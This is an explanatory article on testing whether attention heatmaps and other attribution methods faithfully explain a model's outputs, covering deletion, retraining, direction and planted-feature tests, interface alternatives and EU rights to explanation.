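A developer can test whether a heatmap highlights what the model used by changing the highlighted features and measuring the effect on the output. Searching for alternative attention weights doesn't test this, because it changes the weights, not the input. The developer can also train a model on data whose decisive feature is already known and check whether the heatmap highlights that feature. These tests measure different things, so the same heatmap can pass one and fail another.

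### Deleting the highlighted features

To run a deletion test, a developer removes the most highlighted features, such as the top 10% of words, from each test input and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls. The developer then repeats this on the original inputs, removing the same number of random features instead. If removing the highlighted features lowers the probability clearly more on average, the output depended on them more than on typical features.

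In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a detector of AI-generated product photographs. They counted a map as better than random only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its advantage lay above zero. They also included maps made without the detector, such as a bright blob in the centre of every image.

The test reveals little if the model's output hardly changes whatever is done to the input. The first version of the detector judged 96 of 100 locally edited photographs to be real, and no map did better than random on them. On an improved version, 12 of 17 kinds of map did better than random. A team that tested only the first detector might have concluded that every method was useless. Deletion can also miss a feature that the model used if another feature can replace it. For example, if a review contains both "awful" and "terrible",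 deleting one may barely change the output.

A more general objection is that deletion produces inputs unlike the training data, such as a sentence with gaps. The output may then change because the input is damaged rather than because the missing features mattered. Comparing the result with random deletion corrects for this only partly, because highlighted patches of an image often lie together and leave one large hole, while random patches leave many small ones.

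The result of a deletion test can also depend on what replaces the deleted regions. On the first detector, Kuturin and colleagues tried a blurred copy in one run and the average colour in another. The average advantage of their region-based maps was negative with the blurred copy and positive with the average colour, but neither result was statistically clear.

Some tests avoid a fixed cut-off by deleting each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours some maps unfairly. Suppose one map gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.36. Both rank the words identically, but the first deletes 2.1 words on average and the second only 1.53, so the first will usually change the output more. Huang and Chan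 raise each map's m scores to a power α, chosen so that every map deletes the same expected share π of the words:

(1/m)·Σ_i s_i^α = π

With π at 0.51, α is 2 for the first map and 1 for the second, and the two maps become identical.

For attention models, the developer must also decide whether to recompute the attention weights after deleting words. Huang and Chan do it both ways. Recomputing shows how the model would respond to the altered text, while keeping the original weights isolates the effect of losing the deleted words' content.

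### Masking and retraining

The masking test that Madsen and colleagues applied to the 2019 classifiers avoids unfamiliar inputs, because they trained a new model after each round. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the full texts and record its performance on test data.
2. Calculate the importance of every word in every text.
3. Mask the most important tenth of the words, and keep all earlier masks in place.
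4. Train a new model on the masked texts and record its performance.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model until nothing is left to mask.

They then run the procedure again with random words. The score compares the area between the two performance curves with the largest area possible:

score = (area between the random curve and the heatmap's curve) / (area between the random curve and the level with everything masked)

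Suppose accuracy is 0.9 on full texts and 0.5 with every word masked. Masking half the words at random lowers it to 0.8, and masking the half that the heatmap ranks highest lowers it to 0.6. With straight lines between these points, the area between the random and heatmap curves is 0.10, and the area between the random curve and the 0.5 floor is 0.25. The score is the first area divided by the second, or 40%.

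Recalculating importance in every round deals with redundant words. If a review contains both "great" and "liked", a model may rely only on "great". Once the procedure masks "great", the next model has to use "liked", so a faithful measure will rank "liked" highly and the procedure will mask it too. Madsen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four interchangeable informative features. Their procedure matched the ideal order of removal, but an older version that ranked the features only once did not.

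The table compares attention with two gradient measures on all eight datasets, using the BiLSTM. The scores are percentages, and the three bAbI rows are separate question-answering tasks.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
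| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 |

Attention scored higher than plain gradients on all eight datasets, though only slightly on bAbI-1, and higher than integrated gradients on six. Integrated gradients take about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. These attention results do not cover transformers. Madsen and colleagues tested gradients on the transformer RoBERTa but left out its attention weights because there is no single accepted way to combine the weights of many heads into one score per word.

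A good score means that the highlighted words contain information that a newly trained model cannot recover from the rest of the text. It does not prove that the original model used those words, because masking informative words harms the new models' performance even if the original model ignored them. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure evaluates a type of model, not the particular copy that a company has deployed.

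The procedure can also underrate a heatmap. If it masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the new model can learn this clue. Performance may then rise even though the heatmap correctly identified the word that mattered. Repeated training also makes the test impractical for large language models.

### Checking whether a feature supported the decision

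Since attention weights are never negative, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check whether the top feature supported the decision or opposed it. For each input x, they take the feature x* with the largest explanation score w(x*), ignoring its sign, and remove it. They then measure the change in the model's confidence in its predicted class ŷ:

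ΔC = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without x*)_ŷ

The explanation fails for this input if w(x*)·ΔC is negative. For attention, that means removing the brightest feature raises the model's confidence. For example, if a model is 70% confident that a review is negative, and 78% confident without the brightest word, ΔC is −0.08, so the word lowered the model's confidence in the prediction it appeared to explain.

The table shows the share of failures on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0). Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature. The gradient here is the rate at which the output changes with the attention weight.

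| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

On all three datasets, the brightest feature opposed the prediction in more than a quarter of cases. Multiplying attention by the gradient removed most of these failures, partly because gradients can be negative. Like plain attention, the version that uses only the gradient's size has no negative scores, but it failed much less often, so it must have been better at choosing a feature that supported the prediction.

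The test covers only one feature per input and counts a tiny change in the wrong direction as a full failure. Passing it therefore doesn't show that the feature mattered much. The results also varied between models. Integrated gradients failed in 4% of cases on one model and 23% on another, and most methods failed more often as the researchers added layers.

Other tests can miss this fault. On two models that answer questions about images, attention failed the direction test in about 40% of cases but did well in tests that remove or keep larger sets of features. Those tests average over many features, so they can hide an error in the brightest one.

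### Planting a feature that the model should use

Developers can also train a model on data where they control which feature determines the label, like the pen marks that researchers added to pathology slides. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) did this with text in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". They then trained BERT models to tell the versions apart.

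Since only the gender words distinguish the versions, a good explanation should highlight those words. Wilming and colleagues scale the importance scores s_j to add up to 1 and measure the share that falls on the planted words:

mass accuracy = Σ_j s_j·h_j

Here h_j is 1 for a planted word and 0 for any other. If a sentence has two planted words and the explanation gives 0.9 to one of them and 0.1 to an ordinary word, the score is 0.9. Leaving out the other planted word doesn't lower the score, because one may have been enough to produce the model's decision.

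Wilming and colleagues tested eight methods that use gradients or many altered inputs, but they did not test attention weights. Integrated gradients did best on the BERT models. When only the words for the sentence's subject changed, most methods scored below 0.25, although the trained models classified at least 90% of sentences correctly.

A low score does not show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. BERT may have learned from its original training texts to associate "kitchen" with women, in which case a faithful heatmap would highlight "kitchen" and score lower. Retraining the layer that turns words into vectors raised the scores, which Wilming and colleagues attribute to reduced gender bias. A high score does not prove that a heatmap is faithful either, since the best result on the BERT models came from a simple calculation of how each word varies with the label, which does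 not use the model at all.

A heatmap may highlight a planted feature just because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one set of images, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a useful clue. In a second set, it appeared on half of each animal's images, so it was no help. A third set had no watermarks.

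The networks trained on the first set did use the clue. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. But the five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever set the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while the training set explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave similar results.

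These methods did not include attention weights, so the study does not show that attention heatmaps have the same weakness. The maps may still have correctly shown what affected the output. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, so the watermark did interfere with their predictions. But a watermark highlighted in a heatmap did not show whether the network had learned to use it as a clue. A team that plants a mark should therefore also train a control model for which the mark is uninformative and compare the two models' heatmaps.

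### Blank and misplaced maps

A software fault can make a heatmap meaningless, whether or not the method behind it is faithful. Kuturin and colleagues applied a method that multiplies attention weights by gradients, and it returned a blank map for all 100 images. Methods of this kind did best in Liu and colleagues' test.

The map contained only zeros because the software returned a copy of the attention weights that it had computed separately from the weights used in the detector's output. Changing the copy could not change the output, so the software found no gradient in any of the 24 layers, and the method filled the map with zeros. Fixing this would require capturing the weights inside the attention step, which the researchers did not attempt. The method had produced maps in an earlier run on another version of the detector, so a successful check on one version doesn't guarantee that the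 method will work on the next.

A user could easily take a blank map to mean that no part of the image mattered. Sometimes a map is blank for a legitimate reason. RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes, found no positive evidence in 96 of the 100 images, the same 96 that the detector had judged to be real. The software should therefore report a missing gradient as an error instead of drawing it as zero importance.

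Kuturin and colleagues also found that their evaluation code had misplaced the maps. The detector saw only a central square of each photograph, but the code stretched the map over the whole photograph. Correcting this raised one map's overlap score with the edited regions from 0.398 to 0.489, where 1 is perfect. An interface with the same fault would highlight the wrong objects even if the underlying scores were correct.

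### Whether other methods do better

Kuturin and colleagues compared several kinds of map on the improved detector, using 200 edited and 60 fully generated photographs. The table shows how much more the detector's score fell with each map than with a random one. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero. Occlusion blurs one patch at a time and measures the effect, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

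| Map | Edited | Generated | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 44.9 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 2.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 9.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 1.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.065 | −0.032* | 0.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006* | −0.042 | 0.1 |

Plain attention did worse than occlusion and two of the gradient methods, but better than Grad-CAM on edited photographs. Rollout, which uses only attention weights, came close to occlusion. However, the test may favour occlusion, because both replace deleted regions with a blur.

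Measuring overlap with the edited region instead changes the order. Plain attention scored 0.387 and occlusion 0.256, while a fixed blob in the centre scored 0.462 because many of the edits were near the centre. A developer who chose by overlap would prefer plain attention to occlusion, even though the detector's output depended more on the regions that occlusion highlighted.

Such disagreements are to be expected because the tests measure different things. Deletion measures what affects one model's output on one input, retraining measures what information the remaining text contains, and the direction test covers only the top feature. Tests with planted words measure whether an explanation finds what distinguishes the classes in the data. Integrated gradients did best in GECOBench but scored below zero in the retraining test on SNLI, which used a different model and task.

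Methods that change the input have an advantage in deletion tests, because they measure almost the same thing as the test. Gradients have no such general advantage over attention. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports that changing inputs according to two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation fixed all 60 language-model failures it examined, while changing them according to plain gradients did not fix some. The comparison did not include attention weights.

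### Learning which attention heads to use

Plain attention may do badly partly because averaging mixes useful heads with useless ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let a program learn how much to count each head. Their method, AT2, calculates the importance of a piece of text s as

importance(s) = Σ_h θ_h·a_h(s)

Here a_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the words of the answer, and the sum runs over all heads in all layers. Suppose two heads give passage A weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and passage B weights of 0.1 and 0.4. Passage A has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.25. But if the program has learned coefficients of 0 and 2 for these heads, the importance is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

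To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 altered copies of each of 2,000 examples, hiding each token with a probability of one half. They recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed, and adjusted the coefficients until the importance scores predicted those changes well. This takes about 64,000 runs of the language model, but afterwards the method can score the tokens for a new answer without hiding any.

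On three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effects of deletion better than gradients or average attention did. It performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Removing passages that AT2 scored as unimportant also improved the model's answers to questions that draw on several documents.

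Attention weights therefore contain useful information about what affects an output, but the developer has to delete parts of the input to learn how to extract it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and judged AT2 by deletion, so its success does not show that it would pass other tests. AT2 also adds up separate scores for each passage, so it cannot represent cases where either of two passages would be enough on its own.

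In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to rely on the raw weights. Across four translation models, the average attention a head gave to a relation between words did not necessarily correspond to how well the model translated. The researchers used gradients to find the heads in which more attention to the relation would improve translation.

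Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM needs no training. For each token, it multiplies an attention-based weight by the value vector and by the gradient of the next word's score, so the result reflects what the token contributes. It then sets negative results to zero, which hides evidence against that word. On Llama and Mistral models, it did well when the test deleted the highlighted words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only those words.

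### A test sequence for a development team

A team can start with the checks that take the least effort and stop when the heatmap fails one that matters for its intended use. The team should decide what counts as passing before seeing any results.

1. Check the software. Look for blank maps, missing gradients and misplaced colours, and confirm that altering the captured attention weights alters the output.
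2. Check whether attention does any work. Train a version with equal weights and a few versions from different random seeds, and see how the predictions and heatmaps change.
3. Run a deletion test on a few hundred inputs that the model handles with varying confidence. Compare the heatmap with random deletion, a simple map that ignores the model, and at least one other explanation method. Repeat the test with a different replacement for the deleted features.
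4. Remove the brightest feature alone and count how often confidence rises. Record the size of each rise, so that negligible changes don't count as serious errors.
5. Plant a known clue in the training data and train a control model for which the clue is uninformative. Confirm that the first model uses the clue, then check whether its heatmaps highlight it more than the control model's do.
6. If the model is small enough, use masking and retraining to choose between explanation methods for the task.
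7. Repeat the software, deletion and direction checks whenever the model or the code that draws the heatmap changes.

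## What an explanation interface can show instead

If a heatmap fails these tests, the designer can add a caption, show what happens when the input changes, redesign the model, or leave out the explanation and report how reliable the model is.

### A caption that limits the claim

The easiest change is to keep the heatmap and add a caption. For a film-review classifier, it could read: "Darker words received more attention weight, but they are not necessarily the reason for the rating." A precise caption would also list the layers and heads the weights came from and note any rescaling of the colours.

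The caption can also include a test result. For one of Serrano and Smith's models, it could say that removing the brightest sentence changed the rating of only 14.4% of reviews. Unlike a bare warning, that figure would give readers a specific reason for caution.

Two studies of other displays suggest that text like this may not have the intended effect. Dinu and colleagues suspect that their participants chose models by the error shown on screen, although the instructions told them not to. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether strangers earned more than $80,000, most of them with an AI's help. One group, told in advance that the AI was right 80% of the time, had 31% higher odds of following it than people who saw only its predictions, but the group's decisions were hardly more accurate (79.6% correct against 79.0%). A general statement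 about a system can change how much people rely on it without helping them spot its errors.

Neither study tested a caption about attention weights. A direct test would show the same heatmaps with and without the caption, and ask participants which word the output depended on. Some heatmaps should highlight that word, and others a word that didn't affect the output. A useful caption would make people doubt the misleading heatmaps but not the accurate ones. If it made them doubt both equally, the designer might as well remove the heatmap.

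### Replacing a word and showing the new output

Even a reader who understands the caption still doesn't know what the output depended on. An interface can show this directly by letting the user replace a word and running the model again. In the earlier example with "waste" and "was", the display could look like this:

| Change to the review | Probability that it is positive | Rating |
|---|---|---|
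| None | 2.2% | Negative |
| Neutral word instead of "waste" | 34% | Negative |
| Neutral word instead of "was" | 2.2% | Negative |

The last row assumes that the encoder carries the meaning of "waste" into whatever word replaces "was". Unlike the heatmap, the table would be the same whichever of the two words had the large weight. The table also shows that the model would still rate the review negative without "waste".

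The 34% comes from a calculation that keeps the attention weights fixed. A real interface would rerun the model on the altered text, recomputing the weights, so the number might differ, but it would be the model's actual output. The number also depends on the replacement word. "What a lot of time" and "what a use of time" may get different ratings, so the interface should try several words and show the range.

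Experiments by Akula and Zhu and by Shitole and colleagues support this kind of display. People predicted an image classifier's behaviour better when they saw the effects of changes to the image than when they saw heatmaps.

The main drawback is computation, since each replacement requires another run of the model. Testing every word of an average IMDB review takes 179 runs. Users may also test only what they already suspect. An auditor who never thinks to replace a mention of race will not discover that it matters. The software should therefore try replacing every word in advance and list the largest changes in the model's output first.

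### Features that matter in combination

Replacing one word at a time can mislead when words can stand in for each other. Take the review with "awful", "terrible" and "film", which the model gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the model recomputes the weights after each replacement and gives a neutral word the same attention score as "film".

| Words replaced | Probability that the review is positive |
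|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| "awful" | 0.21 |
| "terrible" | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.50 |

Replacing the words separately raises the probability by 0.18 and 0.01, but replacing both raises it by 0.47. The difference is the interaction between the two words. If f is the model's output, the interaction between features A and B is

I = f(without A and B) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(with both)

Here it is 0.50 − 0.21 − 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.28. A user who saw only the separate results would think "terrible" hardly mattered, but it keeps the rating negative if "awful" is missing.

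The opposite happens when the model needs both features. In the example of a disease that requires two types of cell, removing either type from the slide lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.02, and removing both has the same effect. Each type appears responsible for the whole prediction, so adding the two effects would count the same drop twice.

Testing every pair of words in a 179-word review takes 15,931 runs, and even a 20-word text has more than a million combinations of words. The interface can reduce the number by treating phrases or sentences as units, or by letting the user select several words at once. It can also search for the smallest change that reverses the rating. This change is easy to understand, but there may be several equally small ones, so an interface that shows only one can hide a feature, just as a single heatmap can.

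### Showing several heatmaps

A designer can show some of the other possible heatmaps. These may come from models trained with different random seeds, or from alternative attention weights that give the same output in one model. The display should identify the source.

Averaging the heatmaps hides the disagreement between them. In one set of weights for the "waste" example, "waste" has a weight of 0.85 and "was" has 0.05. In the other set, these weights are swapped. Both words average 0.45, so it looks as if the model divided its attention between them. A bar from 0.05 to 0.85 beside each word would show the disagreement.

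A heatmap can be unfaithful even when the range across training runs is narrow. If the encoder mixes the meaning of "waste" into its representation of "was" in every run, all the heatmaps may highlight "was" even though the information came from "waste".

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that there are infinitely many ways to redistribute attention among the same few words. A reader would learn nothing new from most of these variants. The interface should therefore group heatmaps that highlight the same words and show one from each group.

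Every additional heatmap also takes time to read. Behzad and colleagues cite research in which too much information about a model led people to follow both its correct and incorrect outputs more often. They considered showing participants in their own study a diagram of where the AI tends to err, but decided it could overwhelm them. Several heatmaps therefore probably suit a developer comparing training runs better than someone who has to decide a case quickly.

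### Models built to be easier to explain

Another approach is to change the model so that a large weight on a position is more likely to reflect the word printed there. Tutek and Šnajder did this with BiLSTM classifiers like those in the 2019 debate. Their method, called tying, adds a penalty during training:

L_tying = (δ/T) · Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here e_t is the vector of the word at position t before the encoder processes it, h_t is the hidden state at that position, and T is the number of words. The constant δ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty grows as a hidden state moves further from its own word's vector.

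Tutek and Šnajder then replaced the trained models' attention weights with equal weights and measured how much the F1 score fell. The table shows the drop in percentage points, averaged over five training runs, for one of the two forms of attention they tested.

| Dataset | Standard model, F1 | Loss with equal weights | Tied model, F1 | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.3 | 10.0 | 87.1 | 56.2 |
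| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 9.8 | 91.4 | 39.7 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 21.6 | 91.3 | 31.4 |
| SST | 84.2 | 2.8 | 83.5 | 7.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 2.3 | 95.0 | 3.3 |

The tied models classified about as well as the standard ones but depended more on their attention weights. To explain this, Tutek and Šnajder calculated what each position would predict if it received all the weight. On AG News, the average probability was 0.887 in the standard model, so almost any position could produce a confident prediction. In the tied model it was 0.615, much closer to the undecided value of 0.5, so far fewer alternative sets of weights can give the same confident output.

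The 56-point loss on IMDB leaves an F1 score of about 31, lower than random guessing would achieve on a balanced dataset. The tied model probably gave nearly all reviews the same rating once the weights were equal, which could happen even if each probability had moved only slightly past 0.5.

Attaching a copy of each word's vector to its hidden state had little effect on IMDB, where equal attention weights lowered the score by 10.2 points. The last layer may not have used the copy. Training the model to predict masked words as well as classify the text worked better, and equal weights then lowered the score by 22.8 points.

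Tying discourages hidden states from mixing words but does not prevent it. The experiment shows that the attention weights matter to the output, but it does not show that the output depended on the highlighted words. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful heatmap partly by whether it highlights words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausible. With three encoder layers instead of one, the tied model's loss on IMDB shrank to 7.6 points. Tutek and Šnajder consider their tests with more layers far from conclusive and call the method "by no means foolproof".

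Models that select a few inputs and discard the rest offer a firmer guarantee. If the predictor receives only the selected words, no other word can directly affect the prediction. Sun and colleagues' pathology model limits its final prediction to selected tiles in this way. The selection must happen before the encoder mixes information across words, because after that a selected word's hidden state could contain information from discarded words.

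Even then, the part that selects the words has processed the whole text. Suppose it learns to pass on a comma from positive reviews and a full stop from negative ones. The part that makes the prediction can learn this code and classify the reviews accurately. The interface would correctly show that the prediction used only a punctuation mark, but not which phrase determined the choice of mark. A strict limit on the number of selected words can also reduce accuracy when the evidence is spread over the text.

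*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents image classifiers whose explanations add up exactly to the output. The model first converts the image into learned concepts, such as "wheel" or "yellow", and computes each class's score only from these. The interface can then show how much each concept contributed. In one example, "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The interface can also show which pixels activated each concept.

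These contributions are exact, but they do not show what would happen without the concept. The classifiers are made of units that compute

output = (w·x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where x is the input, w is a learned vector of length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. Let B be 2, w be (1, 0) and x be (3, 4). Then w·x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. All of it comes from the first entry of x, and the second contributes 0. But if the second entry were 0 instead of 4, the cosine would be 1 and the output would rise to 3. A user who wants to know what would have changed the output therefore still needs a replacement test.

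Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that their models remain competitive on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Like tying, their approach requires training a new model, so a company cannot use it to explain a model it has already deployed.

### Reporting reliability instead of a reason

Some users only need to know whether they can rely on the output. An interface can show them the model's accuracy on similar cases to help them decide which outputs to check. Overall accuracy can't do this because it is the same for every case.

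Behzad and colleagues calculated this second figure with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained the tree to separate people whose income the AI had classified correctly from those it had got wrong. Each end point of the tree groups people with similar attributes, and the interface shows how often the AI was right about that group. Participants might see that the AI's accuracy was 80% overall and 82.5% for similar people.

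Each participant judged 40 people after 10 practice cases and learned the correct answer after every decision.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the groups that saw the model's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than the group without AI. Behzad and colleagues did not directly compare the group that saw overall accuracy with the group that saw accuracy on similar cases, and the two differed by less than one decision in 40. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases, so a participant who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

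*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article on medical AI by the same researchers, describes a study with 272 participants that appears to be the same one. It reports that showing people information about similar past cases improved their decisions, while showing overall accuracy did not, and that the information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results do not fully support the claim about confident errors. In four of the eight cases where the AI was wrong, the reliability figures were misleadingly high. In those four, participants who saw accuracy on similar cases had 1.9 times the odds of following the wrong prediction, compared with those who saw only the prediction. The odds were 2.8 times as high for participants who saw the model's confidence, but the difference between the similar-case and confidence groups was not significant.

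When the model was wrong and its reliability figures were low, participants followed its prediction less often. The odds of following it were 0.55 times as high when they saw the model's accuracy on similar cases and 0.61 times as high when they saw its confidence. A reliability figure therefore helps users catch errors only if it is low when the model is wrong. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, so the study is weak evidence about physicians.

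*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that people made slightly more accurate decisions when they saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction (p = 0.049). In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants' accuracy depended strongly on how accurate the AI was, but adding an explanation to the prediction made no significant difference.

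To report accuracy on similar cases, a company needs records of many past outcomes and a sensible way to decide which cases are similar. Rare cases will have few matches, and old accuracy figures may be misleading if the population changes. A model can also be accurate on past cases for a bad reason. A pathology model that detects pen marks may be right about nearly every similar slide from the hospital where it was trained, but fail at a hospital that doesn't mark its slides.

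### Developers, professionals and affected people

Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend whether to grant loans. Its developers want to find faults that affect many applicants, and they have time to investigate. They can replace the postcode in 10,000 past applications and count how many recommendations change. A raw heatmap is less risky for them than for other users, because they can test each idea they get from it.

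A loan officer may have only minutes to decide whether to accept a model's recommendation. The interface can show the model's accuracy on similar cases, which can help the officer judge when to look more closely. It can also mark a passage in the application as a place to start, as with the annotated brain scans, provided the officer can check the passage independently.

The applicant needs to know which data the bank used, whether the data were correct, and what would have led to a different decision. Reliability figures don't help her much, since a model can be right about 90% of similar applicants and wrong about her.

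### What EU law requires

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out what this information must include.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. The case shows that a statement about weights can fail as an explanation, although the weights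 here were not attention weights.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

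The Court also wrote that a national court could accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result. A credit company could, for example, tell the customer what her score would have been with a different address or age. This is close to the replacement display for the film review.

The judgment does not mention heatmaps, so its application to them is an inference. A raw attention heatmap would probably not be enough, because it shows where one step of the model placed weight, but not how this led to the result or what would have changed it. If the decision did not depend on the bright features, the heatmap would also misdescribe the principles that the company actually applied. A heatmap that had passed faithfulness tests might still be useful as part of a written explanation.

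Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

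Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that article unchanged but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then. Systems already in use by that date generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

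A raw heatmap would probably fall short of Article 86 too, though this is again an inference from the wording. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the explanation has to cover what the officer did with the model's recommendation, and a heatmap doesn't show that.
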